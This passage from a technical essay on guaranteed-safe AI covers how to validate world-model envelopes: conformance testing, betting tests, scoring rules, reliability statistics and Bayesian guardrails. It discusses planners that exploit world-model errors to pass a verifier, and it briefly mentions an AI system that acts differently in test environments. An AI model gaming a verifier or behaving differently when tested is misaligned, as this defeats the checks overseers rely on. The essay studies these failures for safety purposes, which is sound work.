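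Suppose the controller earns more when the reservoir is fuller, because a fuller reservoir generates more electricity. Under the range 0 to 25, the verifier can guarantee four days without overflow only if the level starts at 60 or below. Under the range 0 to 12, it approves holding the level at 99 indefinitely, since the gates can release the largest inflow the envelope allows. The controller therefore picks one of the 100 faulty patterns. If an inflow of 25 then arrives, the level reaches 109 within a day, even with the gates fully open. An average of 99.99% over all patterns is almost no evidence about the pattern the controller uses.

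In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) measured this kind of selection in learned world models. The models take a sequence of actions and predict an image-recognition network's compressed representation of the resulting scene. A standard planner samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 whose predicted results are closest to a goal image, samples new sequences around those, and repeats this 30 times. After each round, the team ran the current plan in a simulator to check whether it reached the goal.

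In a task of moving through a door between two rooms, the plans solved 56% of 148 problems after 11 rounds of search, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, even though the predicted distance to the goal kept falling. A plan can look good because it is good or because the model is wrong about it, and a longer search finds more plans of both kinds. Across thirteen combinations of model, task and planner, the final plan failed on between 0% and 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved, and on at least 14% in seven of the combinations.

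When Tian and colleagues kept every action within the range of the training data, the share of lost problems in the two-room task fell from 52% to 37%. In a task where a robot arm moves a cube, it stayed at 16%, because the planner combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicted. The team also tried several scores for telling failed plans from successful ones using the model's output, but none did better than 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The predicted end of a failed plan usually looked as realistic as a real scene.

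A check from outside the planner's objective helped most. A small separate network inferred from the predicted scenes which movements must have produced them, and plans received a penalty when their actions did not match those movements. Success in the two-room task rose from 39% to 76%. The failed plans in that task had exploited an error in the preparation of the training data, which left position labels that disagreed with the images.

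These world models give single forecasts, so the experiments don't measure how often a planner would find gaps in an envelope. An envelope also has some protection that a forecast lacks, because where the modeller has made it wide for lack of evidence, the verifier rejects plans and the search moves elsewhere. The danger is confined to places where the envelope is both narrow and wrong. But a verifier has no more access to reality than these planners had, so it would approve a plan that exploits such a place, and there would be no sign of trouble.

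The search also undermines the usual statistical guarantees. Those of Lützow and colleagues require each new case to be independent of the data used to fit the model, but a planner that searches the fitted model chooses cases that depend on those data. We can solve this by holding the model and planner fixed, running the planner on fresh situations, and counting how often the real outcome falls outside the envelope. The result applies only to that planner with that amount of search. In the two-room task, a test after 11 rounds would have made the plans after 30 rounds look far better than they were.

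Retraining can close the gaps that a planner finds. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) describes the same drift into states that were rare or absent in training, and proposes repeatedly correcting the planner's trajectories and training the model on them. But each retrained model may have new gaps, which the planner will also search for, so validation has to start again.

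Evidence that covers every action mostly comes from the structure of the system. For example, the size of the upstream gates limits how much water the upstream operator can release, whatever pattern our own gates follow. Where no such argument exists, developers can restrict the AI to whole plans that they have tested, but this makes it much less useful. They can also run a second planner whose only goal is to produce outcomes outside the envelope. If this hostile planner fails, that is better evidence than the same number of random trials, provided that it is at least as capable as the AI it stands in for. It also needs somewhere safe to carry out its plans, which is usually a simulator. The simulator's possible outcomes must then also include everything that can happen in reality.

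### What one observation can refute

An accurate inflow reading of 26 refutes the range 0 to 25, but ten thousand days of readings below 25 do not prove it. Lützow and Althoff note that engineers can check conformance for the samples they have but cannot prove it in general.

Software testing offers a precedent. Testers often have a description of what a program may do and want to know whether the finished program stays within it. They call the description a specification, but in our terms it is an envelope, because it lists the outputs that may follow each sequence of events. The *ioco* relation, short for input-output conformance, states the requirement. Simao and Petrenko (2014), in *Generating Complete and Finite Test Suite for ioco*, define it as

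$$\text{out}(P \text{ after } \alpha) \subseteq \text{out}(S \text{ after } \alpha) \quad \text{for every trace } \alpha \text{ of } S,$$

where $S$ is the description, $P$ the program, and a trace a sequence of inputs and outputs. After any sequence that the description allows, the program may produce only outputs that the description allows next.

*A conformance relation and complete test suites for I/O systems* (2019) gives the example of a machine with one button and two possible outputs, coffee and tea. If the description allows either drink after a press, a machine that always serves coffee conforms, because the description only sets limits. If the description allows only coffee, a machine that serves tea even once does not conform. Serving coffee a thousand times doesn't prove that a machine conforms, because it may still be able to serve tea.

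Testers also treat silence as an output with its own symbol, so a machine that does nothing after a press fails the test if the description requires a drink. Otherwise, a silent machine could never violate a rule about outputs. Similarly, if a world model requires an alarm to sound within a minute, the records used to validate it have to include the minutes in which no alarm sounded.

Simao and Petrenko also set out what finite testing can achieve. A set of tests is *sound* if every conforming program passes it, *exhaustive* if every non-conforming program fails at least one test, and *complete* if it is both. The most widely cited method chooses at random, at each point, whether to stop, send an input or check the output. It is complete in theory, but only if testers repeat it an unlimited number of times, and it has no rule for when they have tested enough. Simao and Petrenko show that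 a finite set of tests can be complete if the tester defines the class of possible faulty programs in advance and the program always accepts a waiting input before it produces an output.

Finite tests can thus prove containment if we know all the ways reality might differ from the model. Engineers can sometimes list every fault a small program might have, but nobody can list every way a river, or the people who live beside it, might differ from a model. Tests of such a model can provide only evidence weaker than proof.

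### Testing a probability bound by betting

Credal sets are harder to refute than sets of outcomes. If a model puts the chance of an inflow above 25 at no more than 0.001 on any day, a single day at 26 does not contradict it, because the bound allows such days occasionally. To refute the bound, we need to observe too many of them, which requires a way to decide how many are too many.

*Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) surveys one method, which is to bet against the model. A sceptic starts with a capital of 1, never stakes more than that capital, and accepts only bets that would make no profit on average if the model were right. If the sceptic's capital still grows large, that is evidence against the model.

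Suppose a model gives some event a probability of at most 0.01 each day, whatever came before. The sceptic suspects that the true rate is 0.05. On each day with an event, the sceptic's capital grows by a factor of $0.05/0.01 = 5$. On each day without one, it shrinks by a factor of $0.95/0.99 \approx 0.96$. If the true probability is exactly 0.01, the average factor is

$$0.01 \times \frac{0.05}{0.01} + 0.99 \times \frac{0.95}{0.99} = 1,$$

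so the sceptic neither gains nor loses on average. If the true probability is lower, the average factor is below 1. No distribution in the credal set makes the bet profitable.

The sceptic could still get lucky, and an inequality that Jean Ville proved in 1939 limits how often. In the form given in *Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting* (2021), if $K_t$ is a capital that never becomes negative and never grows on average, then for any $c > 0$

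$$P(K_t \ge c \text{ for some } t \ge 1) \le \frac{K_0}{c}.$$

To see why, suppose the sceptic stops playing on first reaching 20. If the probability of ever reaching 20 is $p$, the average final capital is at least $20p$. If the model is right, the game is not profitable on average, so the average final capital cannot exceed the starting capital of 1, and $p$ is at most 1/20, or 5%. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) explains that when a hypothesis consists of many distributions, this limit holds for all of them at once. The sceptic can check the capital every day and stop at any time without weakening the result.

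If the true rate really is 0.05, the logarithm of the capital grows on average by

$$0.05 \ln 5 + 0.95 \ln\frac{0.95}{0.99} \approx 0.041$$

a day. The logarithm of 20 is about 3.0, so at this average growth the capital reaches 20 in about 73 days. Now make both rates 10,000 times smaller, so that the model allows one event in a million days and the true rate is five in a million. The same calculation gives about 740,000 days, or two thousand years. In both cases the sceptic needs between three and four events on average, but for rare events the wait is far longer. Many of the events that safety specifications are about are rare in just this way.

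Observing many systems at once shortens the wait. A thousand reservoirs provide 740,000 reservoir-days in about two years. But this works only if the bound holds for each reservoir regardless of what has happened at the others. A storm that covers a whole region would violate that condition.

A set of possible outcomes is the extreme case of a probability bound, because everything outside the set has probability zero. A bet on an outcome outside it can therefore pay any amount without being profitable on average under the model, and a single such outcome can multiply the sceptic's money by any factor. With a bound of 0.01, a permitted bet can multiply the sceptic's money by at most 100 on one event, and a sceptic who takes the bet with that maximum payoff loses everything on the first day without an event.

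A sceptic's failure to make money does not confirm the model. Suppose the true rate is 0.02, twice what the model allows. The bet above then has an average growth rate of about -0.8% a day, because it pays off only when events are considerably more frequent. A smaller bet, which multiplies the capital by 2 on an event and by about 0.99 otherwise, would reach 20 in roughly 770 days. A sceptic who doesn't know the true rate can split the capital between the two bets. The successful half then needs to grow at most twice as much to reach the same total. If the true rate is 0.05, this lengthens the wait from 73 days to at most about 89.

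Betting also lets the sceptic concentrate on suspected weak points. The bound is supposed to hold whatever came before, so the sceptic may bet only on days after a storm. If the true rate on those days is 0.05, then 73 of them are enough to reject the bound at the average growth rate, even if the rate over the whole year is well below 0.01. Ville's inequality still applies when a hostile planner chooses the actions, as long as each bet depends only on the past.

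In this example, one bet works against the whole credal set, because the distribution with a rate of exactly 0.01 is the hardest to beat. For more complicated sets, *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) describes playing a separate game against each distribution and counting only the lowest resulting capital. Adding distributions to the set can only reduce that lowest capital, so a wider credal set is harder to refute. *Betting on Bets* (2026) notes that for some sets, no single useful bet of the simple kind above exists.

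### Why passing every test is not enough

A vacuous envelope, one that rules nothing out, passes every test in this section. No inflow falls outside "zero or more", and every drinks machine conforms to a description that allows any output. If a model says only that an event's probability lies somewhere from 0 to 1, a permitted bet must be unprofitable whether the event is certain or impossible. Both factors must therefore be 1 or less, so the sceptic's capital never grows.

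If modellers lose by being refuted and gain nothing by being informative, they have a reason to offer an uninformative envelope. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions*, give the example of a bookmaker who must post a buying price and a selling price for a bet that pays 1 if an event occurs. If the gambler already knows the outcome, a bookmaker who buys above 0 and sells below 1 is certain to lose. The safe choice is to buy at 0 and sell at 1, so we learn nothing about what the bookmaker believes. A modeller facing a planner that is very good at finding gaps is in much the same position.

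We would therefore like a score that rewards an envelope for being both valid and tight. Such scores exist for forecasts that give a single probability. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who reports probability $q$ receives a penalty of $(1-q)^2$ if the event occurs and $q^2$ if it doesn't. Someone who believes the chance of rain is 0.6 expects a penalty of 0.24 for reporting 0.6 and 0.33 for reporting 0.9. A score is *proper* if no other report has a better expected result than the honest one. The Brier score is also *strictly proper*, meaning that every other report has a worse expected result.

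Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011; journal version 2012), in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*, proved that no real-valued score is strictly proper for imprecise forecasts that give a lower and an upper probability. Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, proved a version of this result for credal sets and showed that a proper score must be the same for all forecasts. They call a score proper if an honest report does at least as well as any other under every distribution that the forecaster considers possible.

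The vacuous envelope makes this impossible. A forecaster who knows nothing honestly reports the set of all distributions, which includes, for each outcome, a distribution that makes it certain. A proper score must therefore be at least as high for the vacuous report as for any other, whichever outcome occurs. A forecaster who knows more honestly reports a smaller set, and on average this report must score at least as well as the vacuous one. Since the vacuous report never scores lower, the two scores must be equal for every outcome that is possible under the smaller set, so knowing more doesn't improve the score. A proper score can still penalise a report when an outcome occurs that was impossible under it, but this is the same test that refutes a set of outcomes, and the vacuous report always passes it.

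The philosopher Jim Joyce holds both that beliefs are rational because of their closeness to the truth and that rational beliefs may be imprecise. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, in *Scoring imprecise credences*, use a slightly more general version of the theorem to argue that these two views are incompatible. Similarly, we cannot expect a world modeller, human or AI, to give an honest envelope if we train or pay them according to a single accuracy score.

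In later work, Singh and colleagues get around the theorem by making the score depend on how a decision-maker uses the forecast. The decision-maker pays the forecaster a share of the resulting benefit. If the decision-maker announces in advance how they will combine the distributions in the set, the forecaster has no strict incentive to report the whole set. With fixed weights, for example, reporting only the weighted average leads to the same decision. The decision-maker therefore draws the weights at random after receiving the report. Any distribution at the edge of the set may then affect the decision, and the honest set is the only report that maximises the expected payment, provided that each distribution has a unique best action.

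Schervish and colleagues keep an ordinary score, such as the Brier score, and ask which single probabilities a forecaster would be willing to report if their beliefs form a set of probability distributions. The answer depends on the forecaster's decision rule. If the forecaster accepts any report that is best under at least one distribution in the set, the acceptable reports recover the set exactly. A forecaster who guards against the worst case reports only one number, which under the Brier score is the value in their range closest to 0.5. For a range of 0.2 to 0.7, that value is 0.5, and most of the information is lost. For a range of 0 to 0.01, it is 0.01, the upper probability, which is the number required for a safety specification for a rare event.

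All of these schemes reward honest reports, and an honest report can still lack containment.

Engineers usually treat containment and tightness separately instead of combining them into a single score. Lützow, Urbano and colleagues look for the envelope with the smallest reachable sets among those that contain every measurement. But a smaller envelope is not necessarily more useful. For example, raising the lower end of the reservoir's inflow range from 0 to 5 shrinks the envelope without extending the overflow proof by even a day. Minimising size also tends to push the edge of the envelope close to the most extreme measurements, leaving little or no margin for a larger flood.

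## How much can a finite amount of data certify?

Suppose engineers write down an inflow range before looking at any test data, then compare it with $n$ days of readings and find every reading inside. If the range really misses a fraction $\epsilon$ or more of all days, and the days are independent, the chance of such a clean record is at most $(1-\epsilon)^n$. Once that chance falls to $\delta$, the engineers can claim coverage of at least $1-\epsilon$ with confidence $1-\delta$. Solving for $n$ gives the size of this *zero-failure test*:

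$$n \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\epsilon)}.$$

Confidence here describes the test and not the envelope. Among envelopes that miss more often than $\epsilon$, at most a fraction $\delta$ will pass by luck. At 95% confidence the formula gives these numbers:

| Coverage to certify | Highest miss rate | Clean cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1 in 20 | 59 |
| 99% | 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
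| 99.9999% | 1 in a million | about 3 million |
| 99.9999999% | 1 in a billion | about 3 billion |

For a small miss rate $\epsilon$, the number of cases needed for 95% confidence is close to $3/\epsilon$, because $\ln 0.05$ is about −3. Raising confidence from 95% to 99.9% takes 2.3 times as many cases, but each tenfold reduction in the miss rate takes ten times as many.

The reservoir's credal set put the chance of an inflow above 25 at no more than 0.001 on any day, whatever came before. If days were independent, certifying that bound would take 2,995 days without such an inflow, or 8.2 years of data. But the bound also has to hold on the day after a storm. If a year has ten such days, collecting 2,995 of them takes 300 years.

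### One failure in a billion hours

The last row of the table is close to what some industries require. Civil aviation requires fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of operation. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why this isn't excessive. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, a critical system that just meets the requirement has about a 10% chance of failing at least once.

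In the same year, Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long it would take to test software to such levels. A system that is allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour flights has a mean time to failure of 10 billion hours. With one copy on test, the first failure would take 1.1 million years on average. With 10,000 copies it would take 114 years, and testers can rarely afford more than ten.

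Testing faster than real time helps if the system is slow. By Butler and Finelli's figures, reaching this level for a program that receives one input a day would take 1.3 years if each test lasted a tenth of a second. Software that sets a reservoir's gates once a day might be tested this way, but the river can't be, because it supplies only one day of inflow per day. A simulated river can run faster, but the simulator would then need its own evidence of containment.

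Another shortcut is to multiply small probabilities. If three programs each fail on one input in a million, and the system fails only when at least two of them fail together, then independent failures would cause about three system failures in a trillion inputs. Butler and Finelli reject this calculation because nobody can test independence at that level. They cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more coincident failures than independent failures would produce. In Butler and Finelli's own example, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, so two independent versions would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If joint failures really occur once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would most likely reveal none. The same objection applies to a safety argument that fails only if two envelopes fail at once,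 since a storm that drives inflow out of its range may also make the upstream operator behave in ways nobody has recorded.

Littlewood and Strigini reached much the same limit by a Bayesian route. They assume that failures arrive at a constant but unknown rate, and that the observer starts with no opinion about that rate. After a failure-free time $t_0$, the probability of surviving a further time $t$ is

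$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

After a test without failures, the chance of running equally long again without failure is therefore one half, so claiming a median time to failure of a billion hours requires a billion hours of testing without failure. An observer who claims a median of a million hours after testing for a thousand must essentially have believed it before the test.

A good record on earlier projects adds less confidence than one might expect. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a method has succeeded $n$ times out of $n$, and nothing was known beforehand about its success rate, the probability that it succeeds again is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. If a modelling team's envelopes held in all ten of its previous projects, the probability that they hold in the next one is 11/12, or about 92%, and that assumes the new project resembles the old ones.

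They also consider whether formal proof could replace testing, and note that a proof doesn't show that its description of the product and environment is accurate. Guaranteed-safe AI has the same problem with its world model, and data alone can reduce the uncertainty about the model's accuracy only at the rates in the table.

### What prior knowledge can add

The Bayesian argument leaves one option, which is to start with strong beliefs and justify them. This is hard in practice because an ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a complete prior distribution, and hardly anyone can defend every detail of one. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, assessors specify only the parts they can defend. An early example is *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011). Many prior distributions will agree with a partial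 specification, and *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) treats them as a credal set. The method updates every prior in the set on the test results and reports the least favourable answer.

Suppose assessors are 90% sure, from the size of the gates and the shape of the valley, that the inflow range holds without exception. They say nothing about the miss rate $x$ if they are wrong. After $k$ clean days, the lowest probability that the next $m$ days will also be clean is

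$$\min_x \frac{0.9 + 0.1\,(1-x)^{k+m}}{0.9 + 0.1\,(1-x)^{k}}.$$

This is a simple case of a result that Salako and Muhammad solve for any number of partial beliefs. For a long record, the answers depend only on how the future stretch compares with the past one:

| Length of the next stretch | No prior opinion | 90% belief in validity, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the record | 91% | 99.6% |
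| As long as the record | 50% | 97.4% |
| Ten times the record | 9% | 92.7% |

In the middle row, the least favourable miss rate had about an even chance of going unnoticed so far. The assessors would probably have noticed a much higher rate already, and a much lower one would do little harm in the next period. As the future period gets longer, the worst-case figure falls towards 90%, the assessors' initial belief. Over a period much longer than the record, nearly all the assurance comes from the argument about gates and valleys rather than the data.

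Developers can use this by making only limited claims at first. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a policy called "confidence bootstrapping", in which a driverless vehicle enters service in stages. At each stage, the assessors claim failure-free operation only for a limited future period, and a failure-free record in that stage supports the claim for the next.

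Conservative inference can also use some of the evidence gathered before conditions changed. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives a numerical example of a driverless car that has operated through autumn and winter and now faces spring and summer in the same city. The assessors are 80% sure, for each season, that the car fails in at most one scenario in 10,000. They are also 90% sure that the new season is no worse than the old one, because adverse scenarios make up 9% of driving instead of 14%. The claim to be supported is that the car fails in at most one scenario in 1,000. With 200 failure-free scenarios in the new season and none in the old, the worst-case confidence in that claim is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old season raises it to 89.9%, about as much as 120 more from the new season would.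 Beyond that the gain levels off, because more driving in the old season cannot strengthen the belief that the new one is no worse.

All of this assumes independent cases, and Salako and Muhammad report that small departures from independence can matter a great deal. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that when prior evidence is weak, a longer record without failures can eventually lower the worst-case confidence. If an unreliable system's outcomes come in long streaks, one lucky start could produce a very long clean record, whereas a reliable system with rare, scattered failures would eventually fail. Assessors who cannot rule out long streaks must therefore consider that an extremely long clean record may point to the unreliable system. They face a similar problem with a river that has been dry for a decade.

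### Envelopes fitted to the data

So far we have assumed that the engineers chose the range before seeing the test data. More often, they choose it to fit the data. Every reading then lies inside the range by construction, so the absence of readings outside it is no evidence that the range is valid.

Suppose the engineers set the top of the inflow range at the highest of $n$ recorded daily values. A new day's inflow will be above the range only if it is higher than all of them. If the days are independent and come from the same distribution, each of the $n+1$ days is equally likely to have the highest inflow, so the chance that the new day's inflow is above the range is at most $1/(n+1)$. If the engineers also set the bottom of the range at the lowest recorded value, the new inflow can fall outside the range at either end, and the chance of that is at most $2/(n+1)$.

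Lützow and colleagues extend this reasoning to models of moving systems. Their method starts from a fixed *nominal model*, usually taken from physics, which gives one predicted run for each test. The engineers list the ways reality may deviate from it, such as an error in the starting position, a disturbance to the motor or noise in a sensor. Each kind of deviation has an adjustable limit, and the method searches for the smallest limits that can account for all the measured runs.

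Let $\alpha$ be the list of limits and $r^{(m)}$ the gap between measured run $m$ and the nominal prediction. The method solves

$$\min_{\alpha \ge 0}\; \gamma\alpha \quad \text{such that for every } m \text{ some } \beta^{(m)} \text{ satisfies} \quad |\beta^{(m)}| \le H\alpha, \;\; r^{(m)} = M^{(m)}\beta^{(m)}.$$

Here $\beta^{(m)}$ is a particular set of deviations that would explain run $m$, and $M^{(m)}$ describes how deviations affect the measurements under the model. The matrix $H$ applies each limit at the relevant time steps, and $\gamma$ weights each limit by how much it enlarges the sets of reachable outputs. The objective and constraints are linear in the unknowns, so this is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. Most of the pendulum and robot fits took seconds.

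The matrix $M^{(m)}$ comes from a linear approximation to the nominal model, so when that model is nonlinear, the method adds uncertainty to cover the approximation error. Without this correction, containment can fail. On a simulated drone, uncorrected models fitted for simulation conformance (which requires reproducing the internal states as well as the outputs) covered about 90% of runs when disturbances were small and 70% when they were sixteen times larger. With the correction, the models covered all the training runs and about 96% of new ones, and their sets were 7% to 30% larger.

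The coverage bounds come from *scenario theory*, which studies optimisation problems whose constraints are random samples. Let $\eta$ be the coverage of the fitted model, $n$ the number of measured runs and $d$ the number of adjustable limits. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[\eta] \ge 1 - \frac{d}{n+1},$$

$$P(\eta \ge 1-\epsilon) \ge 1 - \sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\binom{n}{i}\epsilon^i(1-\epsilon)^{n-i}.$$

The first bound concerns the average over all the datasets the engineers might have collected. The second limits the chance that they collected an unlucky one.

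The bound contains $d$ but not the number of unknown deviations $\beta^{(m)}$, which grows with the data, because each run's deviations affect only that run's constraint. We can therefore eliminate them and find which combinations of limits are large enough to explain that run. Each run then rules out some region of a $d$-dimensional space, and the best solution lies at a corner of what remains. At most $d$ runs are needed to determine that corner, just as two readings determine the two ends of the inflow range. A new run falls outside the model only if adding it would move the corner, in which case it would be one of the at most $d$ runs, out of $n+1$, that determine the new corner. Each run is equally likely to be one of them, so the chance that a new run falls outside the model is at most $d/(n+1)$.

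With $d = 1$, the right-hand side of the second bound becomes $1-(1-\epsilon)^n$, which is the zero-failure formula. For larger $d$, the sum equals the probability of at most $d-1$ misses in $n$ trials. Fitting $d$ limits therefore requires as much data as testing a range fixed in advance and observing $d-1$ misses. At 95% coverage and 95% confidence, fitting one limit takes 59 runs, fitting two takes 93, and fitting five takes 181.

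The pendulum has five limits, one each for the initial angle, the initial velocity, the torque, a disturbance to the angle and the sensor noise. With 500 measured runs, the confidence is above $1 - 10^{-6}$ that a new run falls inside the fitted model with probability at least 95%. Lützow and colleagues need about 1,160 runs to raise the coverage to 98% at the same confidence.

### What the experiments found

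Lützow and colleagues first checked the bounds on a simulated pendulum that was 5% longer than the nominal model assumed. For each of the three conformance relations, they fitted models to datasets of 50, 100, 150 and 200 runs, using 200 fresh datasets of each size, and tested every model on 1,000 new runs. Average coverage exceeded the first bound throughout. The second bound guarantees a level of coverage with 99% confidence, so 24 of the 2,400 fitted models could acceptably have fallen below that level, but only 5 did. The bounds were conservative because, for reachset and trace conformance, two to three runs usually determined the solution, while the bounds allow for five.

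They then compared the pendulum, a simulated drone 5% heavier than its model, and recordings from an industrial robot arm. Each fit used 200 runs, and they repeated it on 50 datasets with 100 new runs each. The runs lasted ten steps for the two simulations and five for the robot.

| System | Adjustable limits | Guaranteed average coverage | Full traces covered, model fitted to full traces | Full traces covered, model fitted step by step |
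|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 5 | 98% | 98% | 0% |
| Drone | 16 | 92% | 97% | 0% |
| Robot | 7 | 97% | 98% | 98% |

The zeros do not contradict the theory, because the models in the last column only had to contain each reading separately. For the pendulum, these models contained all the readings of a new run 99% of the time. The linear program could use a different history of disturbances for each reading, while a full trace needs one history that accounts for all of them. On the robot, every joint had its own allowance for measurement noise, which probably let the model reproduce almost any sequence that stayed within the per-step sets. A high coverage figure therefore means little without knowing whether the model had to contain separate readings or full traces.

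Covering the internal states as well made the sets larger. On the drone, models fitted for simulation conformance had output sets 1.67 times as wide in each of two dimensions, or roughly 2.8 times the area, and covered 98% of new runs.

The robot example also shows why engineers try to keep the number of limits small. A separate limit for every input would have meant at least 24 limits, and the guaranteed average coverage from 200 runs would then have been at most 88%. Lützow and colleagues instead tied several deviations together in fixed proportions, estimated from two recordings set aside for this, and assumed that the measured starting states were accurate. If the structure is poorly chosen, the coverage bound still holds, but either the fitted sets are larger than necessary or no limits can explain the data.

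### Holding back data for calibration

In *split conformal calibration*, engineers fit the envelope on some of the runs, then scale it by a single factor, just large enough for the envelope to contain the runs they held back. Only this factor depends on the held-back runs, so the bounds above apply with $d = 1$ and with $n$ equal to the number of held-back runs, however many limits the envelope has. It also doesn't matter how many parameters the first fit had, or whether it came from a linear program or a neural network.

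Lützow and colleagues compared this split version with their own method, setting both to guarantee the same average coverage. For the drone, the split version had to hold back only 12 of the 200 runs to do this. That gave 72% confidence that coverage exceeds 90%, against 86% for their method, which uses all 200 runs. In practice, their method reached at least 90% coverage on all 50 datasets, while the split version fell short on as many as 12, although both produced sets of about the same size.

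Matching the averages favours fitting on all the data, though. An engineer who held back 100 runs could claim 90% coverage with more than 99.99% confidence, but the fit would use less data and the envelope would probably be wider. Calibration needs far fewer runs when the target is demanding. To certify 99.9% coverage at 95% confidence, the bound for sixteen limits requires about 23,000 runs, while calibrating one factor requires 2,995 plus those used in the first fit. Lützow and colleagues mention refined bounds that count only the runs that determine the solution. These would narrow the gap, but neither method can certify this target with fewer than 2,995 runs.

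### Averages, changed conditions and long horizons

Coverage is an average over the distribution that supplied the test runs, so it can be high even if the model always fails under a rare condition. If storms occur on 1% of days, an inflow range that fails on every stormy day can still have 99% coverage. Engineers can test stormy days separately, and 59 stormy days without a failure would certify 95% coverage for storms. But they would then need a separate sample for every condition that matters, including combinations such as a storm during a gate repair, and they would have to identify each condition in advance.

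The distribution also has to stay the same after testing ends. Besides gradual drift, Dalrymple and colleagues mention an AI system that recognises features peculiar to the test environment and acts differently there. No number of test runs would correct for that, because none of them would sample the system's behaviour in operation.

Even when nothing changes, small miss rates accumulate. If the miss rate per step is $\epsilon$, Dalrymple and colleagues' rule supports a guarantee of only $(1-\epsilon)^n$ over $n$ steps. With a miss rate of 1 in 10,000, the guarantee is 99% after 100 steps, 90% after 1,000, 37% after 10,000 and below 0.01% after 100,000. The actual probability of staying safe may be higher, because a miss invalidates the proof but doesn't necessarily cause an accident. For example, an inflow of 26 is harmless if the reservoir is half empty.

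Certifying a miss rate of at most 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 steps without a miss. If the true rate is that high, the chance of getting through the next 10,000 steps without a miss is only 37%. Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives 75% for the same record because it averages over the possible miss rates instead of assuming the highest rate that the data allow at 95% confidence.

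The 37% also depends on the miss rate holding at every step, regardless of what happened at earlier steps. If testing has established only an average rate, the safe calculation is to add the miss probabilities for all the steps. For 10,000 steps at 1 in 10,000 each, the total is 1, which leaves no guarantee.

Testing whole runs avoids this assumption. To certify with 95% confidence that a run of 10,000 steps has at least a 99% chance of staying inside the envelope, testers need 299 independent runs of that length with no misses, however misses cluster within a run. That is about 3 million steps, as many as step-by-step testing would need for the same guarantee. But each run must be as long as the period the guarantee covers. For a ten-year guarantee on the reservoir, the engineers would need 299 independent decades of records, or a decade of records from each of 299 similar reservoirs that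 do not share the same weather.

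## Can learned world models supply trustworthy bounds?

The fitted envelopes in the last section started from a model that engineers wrote, and data set only the size of a few margins. Nobody can write such a model for a busy street or a cluttered workbench, so developers train one on recordings instead. A trained model usually produces a forecast, which developers must then convert into an envelope. They can do this in several ways, each of which leaves a different assumption to validate.

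### The most cautious plausible theory

One way to get a trustworthy bound is to keep many candidate models and act on the most pessimistic. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) develops this into a *guardrail*, a check that runs before each action and blocks it if the risk of harm is too high. Suppose several models fit the data so far and one of them is correct, but nobody knows which. The true probability of harm can't be higher than the highest probability that any of these models gives. A majority vote would not guarantee such a bound, because the correct model could be outvoted.

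On a large committee, someone will predict disaster from almost any action, so the method removes theories that the data have made implausible. A Bayesian learner gives each theory a starting weight, its *prior*. After each observation, the learner multiplies each weight by the probability that the theory gave to that observation, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. The result is the theory's *posterior* weight. Now rank the theories from most to least plausible. The $n$th theory stays on the committee if

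$$P(i_n \mid \text{data}) \;\ge\; \alpha \sum_{m \le n} P(i_m \mid \text{data}),$$

where $\alpha$ is a cut-off between 0 and 1. A small $\alpha$ keeps more theories. The bound on harm is the highest probability that any remaining theory gives.

Suppose there are three theories about the chance that tomorrow's inflow exceeds 25:

| Theory | Posterior weight | Chance of an inflow above 25 |
|---|---|---|
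| A | 0.90 | 0.001 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.2 |

The weighted average of the three chances is about 0.004. The bound is 0.01 with $\alpha = 0.015$, which excludes theory C, and 0.2 with $\alpha = 0.005$, which includes it.

The bound holds if the true theory survives the cut. Data tend to favour the theory that generated them, but an unlucky run can make it look bad. Bengio and colleagues limit this risk with Ville's inequality, where one divided by the true theory's posterior weight now plays the role of the betting sceptic's capital. It never grows on average, so the probability that the true theory's weight *ever* falls below $\delta$ times its prior is at most $\delta$. If $\alpha$ is less than $\delta$ times that prior, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

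$$P(\text{harm} \mid x, \text{true theory}) \;\le\; \max_{i \,\in\, \text{committee}} P(\text{harm} \mid x, i)$$

at every time and for every action $x$.

If our three theories started with equal weights, $\delta = 0.05$ requires $\alpha$ to be below 0.0167, so the cut-off of 0.015 is allowed and the bound of 0.01 holds. But if they had started as three of a thousand equally weighted theories, $\alpha$ would have to be below 0.00005, so C would stay in the committee and the bound would be at least 0.2. A longer list is more likely to include the true theory, but it also requires a lower cut-off, which keeps less plausible theories in the committee.

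The bound has a big advantage over the coverage guarantees of the last section because it applies to all actions at once. A planner gains nothing by searching for weak points if the true theory is among those considered and the weights are exact. The bound also doesn't require independent data, so it still holds when the AI's behaviour changes what it observes. For independent data, Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler rule, which uses the theory with the largest product of posterior weight and harm probability. After enough observations, this theory never underestimates the probability of harm, but the proof doesn't say how many are enough.

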